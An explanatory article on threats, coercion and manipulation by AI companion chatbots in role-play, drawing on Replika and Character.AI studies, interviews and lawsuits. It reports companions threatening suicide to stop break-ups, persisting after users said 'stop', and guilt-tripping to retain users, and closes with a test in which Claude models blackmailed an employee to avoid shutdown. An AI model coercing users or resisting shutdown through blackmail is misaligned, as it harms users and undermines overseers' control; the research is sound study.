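# Threatening and coercive language from AI companions in role-play

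## How AI companions speak in role-play, and what counts as a threat

An AI companion is a chatbot offered or used as a friend, partner or fictional character in a continuing relationship. Much of the conversation is role-play, in which the chatbot speaks as a character and the user usually plays a part too. Sometimes the character threatens the user, narrates blocking the door when the user wants to leave, or sulks until the user stays. One can read such lines as dialogue in a story the user chose, or as pressure on a real person who is trying to do something else, such as go to sleep. Which reading fits depends on the product, how its software produces a line, and what one means by a threat.

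### Kinds of companion product

In *Explaining companion chatbot*, the trade journalist Rijo (2026) defined companion chatbots by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, in contrast with an assistant that just answers a question. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is the clearest example. Each user gets one companion, which they can dress and customise, and which adapts to them over time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, put Replika's user base at over 10 million and studied six years of conversations that users had posted on Reddit. Erotic role-play was at first a feature for paying adults. Luka shut it down abruptly in early 2023, after complaints about unwanted advances, and restored it for selected users a month later. People mostly appear as themselves in apps like Replika.

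On Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai, users write characters and publish them for other people to chat with, so one person may talk to a dozen characters in a week and play a different protagonist with each. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected the text behind 5,761,412 Character.AI characters, written by 337,863 users. Some imitate celebrities, some come from novels or films, and others are wholly invented. The median character had drawn 733 message exchanges, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was nearly 29 million, so a small number of character authors write openings for a very large audience. The researchers also found that many Character.AI users want a romance plot or a story to steer more than they want company, so "companion" is a rather loose label for the platform.

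Some people also use general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as friends or partners, although these products are built for tasks. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed American adults who use assistants for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 19% had named the chatbot and 28% had told it how to treat them.

User counts depend on where one draws these lines. Character.AI's chief executive told a bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that the platform has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). This figure replaces the 20 million from 2024 that researchers commonly cite. It is unclear from the declaration whether the new numbers predate the company's decision in late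 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running but would close if the company could not find a buyer to operate it. The sale includes old conversations, and Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the auction. Talkie may now be the larger platform. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese market review, put it above 30 million monthly users in July 2026, based on an app tracker's estimate.

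Two 2026 surveys of US adults give very different figures for AI companion use, mostly because they define it differently. The Elon researchers classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", whereas Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. The 27% could include anyone who had asked an assistant for personal advice, or used it for amusement, in the past six months. Only 9% of that group had used a chatbot for romantic chat, which is between 2% and 3% of adult internet users. Another 17% had role-played "various scenarios" they might face, which could mean rehearsing a job interview as well as fiction. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts companionship use at 7% among adults under 30 and 1% among those 65 and over.

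Even a small share of a general assistant's users can be a great many people. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. ChatGPT has reached 1 billion monthly active users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). If 2% of them treated it as a partner, that would be 20 million people, more than Character.AI's whole audience.

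### How one line of dialogue comes about

Suppose a character author has published a ship's captain, and a user playing a stowaway sends him a message. The captain's reply depends partly on work done long before the conversation.

The language model behind an AI companion is first pretrained on a very large collection of text, including fiction, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model gives every possible next word a probability based on the words before it. A companion company can use a model that another company has pretrained. According to the research firm Sacra, Character.AI moved from building its own models to using open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others after its founders left.

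The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on sample replies or on people's ratings, which shifts the probabilities. Depending on the samples and ratings, the same pretrained model can become polite and quick to refuse, or willing to stay in character through almost anything.

The character description specifies whom the model should play. On Character.AI, an author must supply a name and a greeting, which is the character's opening message and can run to 4,096 characters. The author can add a tagline, a short description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. The form offers sample text as a guide. The sample greeting that Kieserman and colleagues recorded describes a neighbour who has knocked because his power is out, followed by the question "why won't he leave?" An author can keep the definition private, so that users see the greeting but not the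 fuller instructions behind the replies.

To test how the model uses these fields, Kieserman and colleagues built 40 copies of one character, each with its age, 21, in only one field (the tagline, description, greeting or definition). When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer, so the researchers concluded that all the fields reach the model. They then built 50 more copies with contradictory ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more contradictions a copy contained, the more likely it was to give an age that appeared nowhere in its description. The test was small and age is a simple fact, but the results give a character's author little reason to trust that "never hurts the user" in one field will override "ruthless" in another.

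Most character creators write very little. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found a long description for 33% of the characters they collected and a definition for only 4%. The greeting therefore provides most of the setup. Lee and Joseph point out that it prompts both the model, which continues from it, and the user, who learns from it what sort of scene this is.

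The last ingredient is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. The software joins the description and the conversation into one long text and has the model extend it a word at a time. If D stands for the description, H for the conversation so far and w₁, w₂ … wₙ for the words of the reply, then

P(reply) = P(w₁ | D, H) × P(w₂ | D, H, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | D, H, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". At each step the software usually draws a word at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same message can get a mild answer on one occasion and a menacing one on another. The platform may also run filters over what goes in or comes out.

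Pretraining and fine-tuning fix the function P before the chat begins. The character's author supplies the description D, and the user and the model build up the conversation history H. The same threatening line can therefore have different causes. The model may be likely to produce possessive lines in any romance, the description may ask for a jealous captain, or the user may have spent two pages provoking him. Once a threat appears, it becomes part of H and makes further threats more likely.

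### Actions between asterisks

Role-play messages usually put actions between asterisks and leave speech unmarked. A user playing a stowaway might type "\*crouches behind the barrels\* You never saw me," and the captain might reply "\*draws a knife and smiles\* Come out, or I'll feed you to the sharks." People wrote scenes this way on forums and chat servers long before a language model could play one of the characters.

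Role-play narration describes force as already happening to "you". When the captain grabs the stowaway's wrist between asterisks, nothing touches the user, but the user isn't asked for permission either. Character authors also often write the user's part. One popular greeting that Kieserman and colleagues quote casts the user as assistant to the singer Jungkook, who is a chief executive in the story. Before the user types anything, the narration has "you" object to the workload, and Jungkook rebukes "you" with "Good girls don't talk back, do they?"

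### Threats, coercion, manipulation and abuse

A threat is a statement that something bad will happen to the hearer, or to someone the hearer cares about, often unless the hearer complies. "I know where your brother works, and he'll pay for this" is a threat even though it contains no demand. In a warning, the speaker does not claim to cause the harm, as in "You'll be exhausted tomorrow."

Coercion is getting someone to act by making the alternative unacceptable, typically through a threat. "Stay another hour or I'll send your photos to your sister" is an attempt at it, which succeeds only if the user stays for that reason. (Philosophers disagree about what makes an alternative bad enough to count.)

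Emotional manipulation uses guilt, fear or similar feelings to steer someone in a way that bypasses their judgement. For example, a companion might say, "Go, then. I'll sit here in the dark wondering what I did wrong." This makes leaving feel cruel, even though the companion hasn't threatened harm or taken away any of the user's options.

Verbal abuse is hostile language that insults, humiliates or frightens, such as "You're stupid, and you bore me." It does not have to pressure the user to do anything.

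Companions also produce a kind of line specific to narrated role-play, called coercive restraint here, which implies that the user cannot leave without the chatbot's permission. A typical example is "\*grabs your wrist\* You're not going anywhere". The line doesn't threaten a consequence for leaving, because the narration treats leaving as impossible.

Published categories do not exactly match these definitions. Zhang and colleagues have no separate category for threats. They put threats of physical harm under "physical aggression", threats against humanity under "antisocial behavior", and words meant to frighten under "verbal abuse", so their table gives no total for threats. They describe their "control" category as coercive, but in their example a user asks whether to leave work early and the companion says yes, because "you want to spend more time with me". That is clingy, and perhaps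 manipulative, but it does not make any alternative unacceptable. Kieserman and colleagues put controlling behaviour under "unhealthy attachment" and group yelling and humiliation with violence. The material they coded was character descriptions, which record how an author wanted a character to behave rather than what it said in conversation.

### Whom the threat is aimed at

The captain's line about the sharks is a threat by one character to another. It gives the stowaway a reason to come out from behind the barrels, and the user, who decides what the stowaway does, can have him surrender, fight or jump overboard. No decision the user has to make outside the story depends on the threat.

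Suppose the user types, "I have to log off, I've got an exam tomorrow," and the companion replies, "\*bars the cabin door\* Nobody leaves my ship alive." The captain is still fictional, and the same words would have suited the earlier scene. But here they respond to a decision the real user is making about sleep and an exam. The same is true of a threat that bears on whether the user spends money, tells a parent something or sees a friend. The useful test is whether the threat gives the character or the user a reason to act, and what it gives them a reason to do. Violent language is a poor guide, since the threat involving sharks is more violent than the one involving photos but matters less.

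The test can be hard to apply. "I have to go" may be the stowaway's line or the user's, and the model receives both in a single stream of text. Many users put brackets or a label around what they say out of character, meaning as themselves and outside the story, but they don't have to. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Replika narrates grabbing the user by the hair for a kiss. The user types "STOP", Replika asks whether it should stop, and the user has to say so again. On a single-companion app, the test can be even harder to apply because the user may not be playing a separate character. When a user appears as herself and her companion of two years threatens to hurt himself if she logs off, the character he is addressing is also the person deciding whether to leave.

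### Three candidate causes

There are three competing explanations for why companions produce such lines. The first is that pretraining included a lot of fiction in which lovers, captors and villains talk this way, and the model continues the pattern. The second is engagement optimisation, in which companies train, select or design chatbots so that people use them longer or return more often, and threats and guilt remain because they keep users in the conversation. The third is that users and character authors ask for these scenes in the character descriptions and messages they write.

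## Recorded cases and counts

The companies that run AI companions have full records of what their chatbots have written, but outsiders mostly rely on what users choose to share in screenshots, app reviews, interviews and lawsuits. The largest such collection covers Replika up to March 2023, and many of the newer cases come from Character.AI.

### Replika conversations on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues downloaded the public posts on r/replika, the largest online forum for Replika users, from March 14, 2017 to March 14, 2023. People there often post screenshots of their chats. The researchers ran text-recognition software over 40,243 images, discarded 4,853 that had no usable text, and identified the speaker by which side of the screen the words were on. This gave them 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. An excerpt is usually a few exchanges long and comes with the user's post about it.

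Two of the researchers then took a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. They used the first 400 to build a list of harmful behaviours, coded another 400 independently to see whether they agreed, and split the remaining 1,200 between them. They gave each excerpt a single label for the main harmful thing Replika did in it, or no label if they found nothing harmful. They gave their definitions, with examples, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which labelled the other 33,390 excerpts.

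To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of excerpts on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two researchers scored above 0.67 in every category. GPT-4o scored 0.66 against the human labels on the 2,000 excerpts, and 0.75 when the researchers reviewed 30 of its harmful labels from each category.

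The researchers call these scores acceptable, but such scores leave room for a lot of error when most excerpts are harmless. If two coders each label 23% of excerpts harmful, they would agree on about 65% of excerpts by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 means they agree on about 88%. They disagree on the other 12%, which is about half the size of the 23% that each coder labels harmful.

GPT-4o also seems to have applied the harmful labels more freely than the researchers did. The researchers found harm in 454 of 2,000 sampled excerpts, or 22.7%. The published figure for the whole collection, most of which GPT-4o labelled, is 29.3%. A random sample of that size should come within about two percentage points of the true share, so chance does not explain the gap. At the researchers' rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of the reported 10,371.

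The table lists all 13 behaviours. Its last column divides each count by the full 35,390 excerpts.

| Main harmful behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 1,036 | 10.0% | 2.9% |
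| Physical aggression | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 468 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Biased opinion | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

(These counts add up to 10,314, which is 57 short of the researchers' overall total.)

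The 29% figure therefore covers much more than threats. The most common label, misinformation, includes Replika's guess that the French Open is a golf tournament. Physical aggression, verbal abuse, control and manipulation are the four behaviours closest to threatening or coercive language. Together they account for 2,487 excerpts, or 24% of the harmful ones and 7% of the whole collection.

Even the 7% figure includes more than threats against users. "Physical aggression" also covers violence against other characters in a story and approval of real violence, as when a user asked about hitting a brother with a belt and Replika approved. The figure also misses some threats because of the single-label rule. If Replika threatened a user during an unwanted sexual scene, the excerpt would probably count only as sexual misconduct.

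Most of the physical aggression took place in role-play. In one excerpt the user typed "\*falls to the ground\*" and Replika narrated shooting the user in the head, to which the user replied "What???!!!!" Verbal abuse also turned up in ordinary conversation. One user asked what Replika had learned about them and got the answer "You're a failure." (The researchers paraphrased their examples so that nobody could trace them.)

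### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues also sorted Replika's part in these exchanges into four roles, based on whether Replika or the user introduced the harmful behaviour and whether Replika took part in it or only encouraged it.

Replika is a "perpetrator" when it introduces the harmful behaviour and carries it out, as with an unprompted insult. It is an "instigator" when it introduces something harmful and draws the user in. In the researchers' example, Replika narrates coming back with two beers and a bottle of cocaine, and the user's character then overdoses. Replika is a "facilitator" when the user starts and it joins in, as when a user passes it a joint in the story and it passes more. It is an "enabler" when the user starts and it only approves or doesn't object. For example, Replika replied "LETS DO IT!!!" to a user who wrote of wanting to take a long dive off a tall building.

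The researchers give examples of each role but do not count the excerpts that fall under it. The missing counts matter because the share of threats that Replika introduced unprompted would be direct evidence of whether users ask for them.

The roles are also hard to assign in role-play. The researchers treat the shooting as a case of Replika acting as perpetrator, which seems fair given that the user had only fallen over. But the user had opened the scene and left Replika to decide what happened next, and a screenshot can leave out earlier messages that set a violent tone. Some users deliberately provoked Replika. A popular challenge on the forum was to hand it a virtual gun or knife and see what it would do, and some users reported that it narrated killing animals or committing murder. Those excerpts show that Replika could write such scenes, but users had first given it a weapon.

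### Complaints in app reviews

App reviews come from a wider group than forum posts, whose writers tend to be enthusiasts, and include reviews by people who tried Replika briefly and deleted it. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short reviews for lack of context and those longer than 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reduce the cost of automated labelling. Software then picked out 35,105 reviews with a negative tone. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

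The remaining 800 make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected. This probably undercounts the complaints in the full set, because the researchers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged. The long reviews they dropped may also have included some of the most detailed accounts.

Sexual harassment sometimes involves threats or coercion. This is clearest in the 177 reviews, 22% of the 800, that describe Replika carrying on after the user had objected. One reviewer refused its advances by saying they were already in a relationship, and Replika replied with a threat in the strict sense, that it would tie them up and have its way with them. In another 85 reviews, controls meant to prevent this had failed. The advances continued after users downvoted the replies, typed "stop", or set Replika to be a friend or brother. One customer who had paid for the "romantic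 partner" setting complained that Replika "assaults using asterisk roleplay".

Claims about the real world frightened some reviewers. Several felt that Replika was watching them through their phone's camera, and in some cases it said that it could. One wrote that it claimed to have recorded a video of them during the chat and said it would send it to them later. No video arrived, and Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such claims to hallucination, in which a model produces a false statement as though it were true. The user had no easy way of knowing that, and unlike a danger within a story, the threat was plausible because the user's phone did have a camera.

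In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages followed by an offer of a paid subscription, sometimes with a blurred picture that they could pay to see. Only 23 complaints fell under role-play specifically, though another 317 reviews were too vague to classify. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors. Some reviewers reported that Replika continued sexual role-play after they had told it they were underage.

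The share of each month's reviews that complained of harassment rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies. It peaked at 2.97% in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, which must be a slip, since its data end two months earlier. The share fell after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' data and the company restricted sexual features. The peak came just before the press took up the story, so reviewers were probably not copying the news. The pattern suggests that particular product decisions made the behaviour more or less common, although so few events cannot prove it.

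The software behind these findings is old. Replika used GPT-2 from March 2020, had access to GPT-3 from that June until about January 2021, and by August 2021 was running its own fine-tuned version of GPT-2. These models easily lost track of a conversation. When a user said her daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday. The researchers coded the reply as disregard, but the model may simply have failed to follow. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, though it could also keep up a menacing character for much longer.

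### Sixteen young adults

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) covers newer products. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Some used Character.AI, Replika or Kindroid, and others treated ChatGPT, Claude or another general assistant as a partner. Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants were then invited to go back through their chats and share screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation, and 13 did so.

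The most serious case involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI who had started a relationship with a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. She did not know the book, and at first the character seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her that she looked like an idiot and was overreacting. When she said she was putting on a dress for a party, he told her to change because it would attract attention. She eventually tried to break up with him, and he answered, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself."

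This is both a threat and an attempt at coercion, though the attempt failed, since the relationship was over by the time of the study. The woman told the researchers that the threat "scared me a lot" even though he was not a real person, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. She had chosen the character but had not made an informed choice about what he would say. A reader of the book might have recognised the suicide threat as something this character would say, but she heard it while trying to end the relationship.

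The same woman described telling her companion to stop when it turned a scene about dinner into a sexual one. The companion apologised and then did it again. Years earlier, many reviewers of Replika, a different product with a different model, had complained of the same behaviour.

Another 21-year-old woman on Character.AI had a boyfriend in real life. Her companion jealously asked why she had "another man", and she began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted a little better to that. When she travelled to the boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One read "I could be better." She recalled these messages in her interview and did not share screenshots, so the wording may not be exact. They contain no threat, but they reached her outside any scene she had opened.

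In the third case, a 23-year-old woman used an app called BIMOBIMO, which gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. She said these quarrels quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to continue. Another participant was trying to follow a lecture in a classroom role-play when her companion, who was playing the professor, became fixated on the male student sitting next to her. She spent the scene defending herself against an accusation that she was unfaithful.

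Chen and Hiniker conclude that such companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that some companions behave in ways that hold onto users, and that at least one app earned money when its companions did so. Interviews with users cannot establish what a company intended, or whether a quarrel came from the company's design or from how its model plays a jealous boyfriend. The researchers also recruited partly by contacting people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and acknowledge that these people may have had unusual experiences.

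### Allegations in lawsuits

Court documents can contain chats that users never meant to publish. But the party that selects the chats is trying to win a case, and a complaint states what the plaintiff intends to prove.

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (Kentucky Attorney General, *Complaint*). The state wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the company from deploying what the state calls dangerous technology that manipulates users (The Record, *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*). The state first released a redacted complaint, then filed the full text in October. The full text alleges that chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

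*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several of the newly public conversations, all from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly called a user who was worried about their weight "ugly as hell" and "a whale" and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who said they were thinking about cutting themselves to go further. In March 2025, a third user emailed Character.ai's help centre to complain that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

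These lines are verbal abuse combined with encouragement to self-harm. That may well be worse than a threat, but they are not threats as defined earlier, because the chatbot does not say that it will bring about the harm. The state says that some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age. It is also unclear what led to the lines. A user may have picked a character whose author described him as a bully, or a friendly character may have turned on someone in distress. A user's distress would be just as real in either case. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not, but one journalist's test more than a year later, after the company had added safety measures, is weak evidence of what happened in 2025.

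Two earlier lawsuits also concern teenagers. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to his suicide. The company and Google, which she had also sued, settled with her in January 2026, so no trial tested her account. In December 2024 two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had talked to a 17-year-old boy about self-harm and, after he complained that his parents limited his screen time, had expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. They also alleged that the platform had exposed a younger girl to sexual content. The alleged remark about parents did not threaten the boy, though it may have given his parents reason to be frightened.

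The 17-year-old's mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had become paranoid, had daily panic attacks and had cut his arm in front of his siblings. When she took his phone to look for an explanation, he bit her hand. She testified that Character.AI chatbots had been exposing him to sexual exploitation for months. She witnessed his behaviour herself but inferred its link to the chats.

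Officials have repeated many of these allegations, which can make the number of cases look larger than it is, because a filing that cites another filing does not add a new conversation to the record. The Louisiana Attorney General announced a letter from state attorneys general to a dozen companies. It cited alleged cases of chatbots encouraging teenagers to commit suicide and murder, as well as internal Meta documents that had permitted the company's assistants to engage in romantic role-play with children. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy on October 14, 2026 that any sale must deal with child safety, relying partly on Kentucky's complaint.

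### What the samples can say about frequency

The obvious trouble with posted excerpts is that people post what strikes them. Suppose that a user is k times as likely to post a harmful excerpt as an ordinary one. If p is the harmful share among posted excerpts, then the harmful share r among all comparable stretches of conversation is

r = p / (p + k(1 − p))

Zhang and colleagues published a figure of 29.3% for harmful excerpts, but they counted excerpts that users had selected, and said so. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 29% of Replika's conversations were harmful. The rate across all conversations would be 29.3% if users were equally likely to post harmful and harmless exchanges, about 4% if they were 10 times as likely to post harmful ones, and about 0.4% if they were 100 times as likely. The Reddit data can't show which ratio is right. For some kinds of harm, users could be less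 likely to post the exchange than a harmless one, because they may be too ashamed to share something humiliating or sexual.

The app reviews have a different denominator, since one review may cover a single conversation or two years of them. Users who tolerate the behaviour may also never mention it. The interviews are too few to give a rate. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample of young adults with AI partners, one suicide threat among them would be consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to about 30%.

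The frequency of threats also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per person. If each conversation independently had a one in a thousand chance of containing a threat, someone who talked to a companion once a day would have a 31% chance of encountering at least one within a year. A company could truthfully describe such replies as very rare even though nearly a third of its daily users encountered one that year.

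These sources are good evidence that companions on more than one platform have continued after a clear "stop". They also include specific, plausible user accounts of a companion threatening suicide to prevent a break-up. The sources can support rough comparisons over time, as with the rise in complaints about Replika in late 2022, if people's reviewing habits did not change at the same time. To measure an actual rate, researchers have to choose the conversations themselves. They can send companions a fixed message, such as a goodbye, and record every reply, or draw a random sample from a company's logs while protecting users' privacy.

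## The view that the threats come from fiction in the training data

According to the fiction explanation, companions threaten people because the stories they learned from are full of possessive lovers, kidnappers and menacing machines. On this view, a threat can appear without anyone wanting it. When a user starts a romance or a thriller, the model continues it the way such scenes usually go, and they often include lines like "You're not going anywhere."

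The argument is strongest where a user tries to leave. Most real goodbyes are uneventful, but novelists seldom write about those. When a character in a novel says she is leaving, there is a fair chance that something will stop her. A model that has learned this pattern may respond to a real user's goodnight as if it were a turn in the plot. One young woman's Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she broke up with him, a point where many novelists would write a crisis.

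### How a jealous cue changes the next line

Suppose a companion is playing a user's boyfriend, and she types that she is home late because she had dinner with Daniel from work. If the model's reply begins "\*his jaw tightens\*", what is it likely to write next?

The scene could belong to a gentle romance, in which he admits he was worried, or to a dark one, in which he tells her what will happen to Daniel. The chance of a threat is then

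P(threat) = P(dark) × P(threat | dark) + P(gentle) × P(threat | gentle)

Suppose, for illustration, that the next line is a threat in 20% of dark scenes and 1% of gentle ones, and that the scene has a 10% chance of being dark before the jaw tightens. The chance of a threat is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 3%. If tightening jaws are ten times as common at this point in dark scenes as in gentle ones, the odds that the scene is dark go from 1:9 to 10:9. The chance of a threat rises to 11%, although nobody has made a threat yet. If the model then writes a threat, the scene is almost certainly dark, and the chance that the following line is also a threat is about 19%.

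A real model has no list of genres and doesn't do this calculation, but the effect is similar. The user in this example only mentioned a dinner. The model itself added the detail about the jaw, through random sampling, and then had to continue from it.

Some evidence suggests that novels teach models about charged scenes like this one. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On novels outside the training data, the version trained on fiction correctly predicted 66% of the hidden words, compared with 54% for the other. It was also better at predicting words such as "you", "her" and "want", even in Wikipedia articles.

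Roland and So then looked for the passages where learning from fiction had helped most, and kept one from each of 50 novelists. Every passage had several characters talking, thinking about each other or touching, and most came at high-stakes moments. When they had the fiction-trained version generate sentences, about half contained dialogue, including "when i die, you will be my wife."

A tense cue makes conflict more likely, but fiction resolves conflict in many ways. One of the 50 passages opens with a man clenching his jaw. He wants to argue with the woman he loves, who has told him from her hospital bed to go and rest, but he gives in and offers to come back with dinner. Roland and So did not count threats, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model that has learned from novels would resolve a conflict with coercion.

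### How much fiction the models learn from

The best-documented collection is BookCorpus, a set of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model, and Google used it for BERT. Its creators published little about its contents, but Bandy and Vincent examined the files years later. Their paper, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), reports that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct. Romance made up 26.1% of the collection, compared with 16.0% of the books publicly listed on Smashwords in 2021. Another 5.9% were thrillers, 5.4% were in a vampire category and 4.1% were horror. One book, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, was tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords.

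Genre is only a rough guide to how the characters talk, since many romances contain no coercion. Counts of "toxic" language in BookCorpus don't settle the matter either. One count defined "toxic" to include flirtation and anything sexual as well as threats, according to *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025).

BookCorpus is tiny by current standards, but later collections also include many novels. Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction, which would be some 57,000 books.

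Fan fiction, which amateurs write about existing characters or celebrities, is another large source. Some companion users suspect that their bots learned from fan fiction about dubious consent. The largest non-commercial fan fiction site, Archive of Our Own, held 17.8 million works in June 2026. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the site, has confirmed that its works were in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web that AI companies train on. The nonprofit's *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* explains that it asked Common Crawl in December 2022 to stop copying the site but could not remove what was already there. Somebody later packaged about 12.6 million of the works for download, according to the *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. Hugging Face disabled access after a copyright complaint.

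*Trigger Warnings* (2022), a paper on detecting violence in fan fiction, found that 571,525 of the 7,866,512 works it collected from the archive, or 7.3%, carried the label for graphic violence. Writers can decline to use the labels, so the true share is probably higher. The label also doesn't cover scenes in which a jealous lover frightens someone without injuring them.

Fan fiction is still a small part of the web. A journalist at Gizmodo put the archive at 32 billion words in 2019, several times the length of the English Wikipedia. If a company trained a model on 3 trillion words and included every one of those, they would make up about 1% of the total. Some developers have also left fan fiction out. The team behind *The Pile* (2021), a widely used public dataset, considered adding a fan-fiction collection and decided against it because other text was easier to obtain. It also passed over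 Literotica, a site for erotic stories. (It did include a newer version of BookCorpus.)

Outsiders mostly have to guess what recent models were trained on. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, point out that datasets of trillions of word pieces built from Common Crawl come with no summary of their contents. They had to train software to sort the pages by topic and format before anyone could see what was in them. Companies that sell companions can also add private data that outsiders can't sort.

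Fine-tuning can also add fiction, in a more concentrated form. An early case was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Nick Walton released in 2019. He fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on interactive stories from the website Choose Your Story, which address the player as "you". Players typed their actions, and the model narrated what happened to them. In such stories, guards seize you and monsters corner you without your consent, so the model learned the same kind of narration that companions now produce between asterisks.

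Volunteers who make open companion models have also fine-tuned them on role-play chats. PygmalionAI, for instance, gathered logs that users had exported from Character.AI. Threats learned from such logs don't clearly support the fiction explanation, because the logs contain scenes that users asked for and lines that an earlier companion wrote. The threats may therefore reflect users' tastes or the behavior of another company's product.

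### Experiments that change the stories

To show that menacing fiction in the training data causes menacing replies, researchers have to change the stories and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because finding such fiction in the data doesn't prove that it has this effect.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, did this after finding that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. The test gives a model control of a fictional company's email. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

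Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the model treated the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it. The model's safety training at the time was almost entirely ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction.

To test this, researchers generated stories in which AIs behave well and trained a model on them before the usual chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The narration explained what the AI was thinking and why it acted. Training on the stories alone reduced misbehaviour. Combining them with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison,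 adding about 12,000 stories to a set of documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Stories can change whether a model makes a threat, even when they contain no threats. It is harder to conclude that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good examples can improve a model's conduct whatever caused the misconduct, and other kinds of text also worked. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's misconduct to nearly zero without fiction, by training it on chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas.

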